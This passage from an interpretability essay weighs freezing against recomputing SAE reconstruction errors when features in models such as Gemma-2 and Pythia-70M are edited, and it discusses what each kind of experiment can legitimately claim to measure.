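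It is also hard to guess how much harm an unusual activation will do. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues compared two ways of removing the errors from Gemma-2-2B: setting them to zero and setting them to their averages. They expected zeroing to disrupt the model more, since it should take the activations further from anything the model normally processes. In one experiment, zeroing the errors in a few neighboring layers did lower faithfulness more sharply than setting them to their averages. But in the restoration experiment, where they removed the errors and returned later features to their original values, the model recovered better after zeroing. Restoring the top 100 features in layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness back to 1.0.

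Distance from normal activations is thus a poor substitute for measuring the effect on the output. Li's test on Pythia-70M is the one direct measurement of that effect. Frozen errors did badly in it because they left in place an excess in the reconstruction that the model's own change in the error would have cancelled.

### The case for recomputing and its main objection

Recomputing the error lets the real model respond to the edit. This is the relevant experiment for predicting how a model will behave when a feature is suppressed, because the model in use has no frozen errors. It also doesn't require SAEs at later layers.

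The main objection to recomputing the errors is that the edit's effect can pass through terms nobody can interpret. Suppose a researcher zeroes a feature for plural subjects and the model switches from "are" to "is". Some or all of the effect could have traveled through the later errors rather than through later features for plurality, and the output would look the same. Kutsyk and colleagues warn that the errors in attribution graphs often "carry a non-trivial share of causal influence", especially on complex, rare or unusual prompts.

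Attempts to explain the errors have had limited success. Kutsyk and colleagues tried to train crosscoders, dictionaries that share one set of features across several layers, to find features that single-layer SAEs miss. Many of the crosscoders' features never became active, and they couldn't get the reconstructions they wanted. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the errors of an existing SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The new SAEs left about 54 percent of the variance unexplained in the linearly predictable part of the error and 59 percent in the rest. The features from the unpredictable part were also somewhat harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues suspect that much of this part is something other than features an SAE has yet to learn. If so, more training will not turn it into readable features.

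Errors are also hard to trace back to earlier features. For the same model, Engels and colleagues used the SAE reconstructions of the components just before a layer to predict the error at that layer. Each component predicted only about 6 to 10 percent of the error's variance. A graph with edges from earlier features to errors based on these predictions would leave most of each error unexplained.

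The objection limits what a researcher can conclude from a recomputed run, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong. A clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. Freezing the errors blocks the uninterpreted route during the experiment without making it any easier to understand, and the route is open again whenever the model runs normally.

### A claim about the features alone

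Defenders of freezing can accept most of these points. Their reply is that a frozen-error experiment doesn't try to predict what the model will do. It asks how the output would change if the features responded to the edit and the errors stayed as they were, and for that question freezing is the right procedure. Guo and colleagues state the general principle in their study of feature edits: "A specified intervention calls for a specified estimand." (An estimand is the quantity that an experiment is meant to measure.)

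Dong similarly argues that whether an intervention is well defined depends on the effect of interest. In Dong's example, a trial compares rates of heart disease between patients whose diet keeps their total cholesterol high and patients whose diet keeps it at a medium level. Total cholesterol is mostly the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two patients can have the same total with very different amounts of each, so changing the total has no single effect on heart disease. The same intervention might be well defined for some other health outcome.

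Setting later features to chosen coefficients is similarly ambiguous, because many activations share the same coefficients and differ only in their errors. Stating that the errors kept their original values removes the ambiguity, even if no activation has that combination of coefficients and errors.

The reply is sound if researchers claim only what the experiment measures. Suppose that zeroing a feature lowers the probability of "are" by 10 percentage points when later errors are frozen. A researcher can report that the feature has this effect through later features, with the errors held at their values on the original prompt. The experiment doesn't show that zeroing the feature lowers the probability by 10 points in the original model. Readers of an attribution graph can easily miss this difference, because the graph describes a model with constant errors and they usually want to know about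 the original.

Even with careful wording, it is unclear what "the features alone" refers to. The phrase should mean the features that the SAE finds, but in the two-dimensional example the researcher inserted coefficients of 0 and 0.8, and the SAE encodes the resulting activation as 0 and 0. The measured effect is that of the inserted coefficients, and it is unclear whether it is evidence about a feature that the SAE no longer detects. Researchers can check how serious this problem is in a given experiment by encoding each patched activation again. If the new coefficients are close to the inserted ones, the result can fairly be called an effect of those features. If many of them differ, the result is an effect of adding certain vectors to the model, and the features' names may no longer describe what the later layers received.
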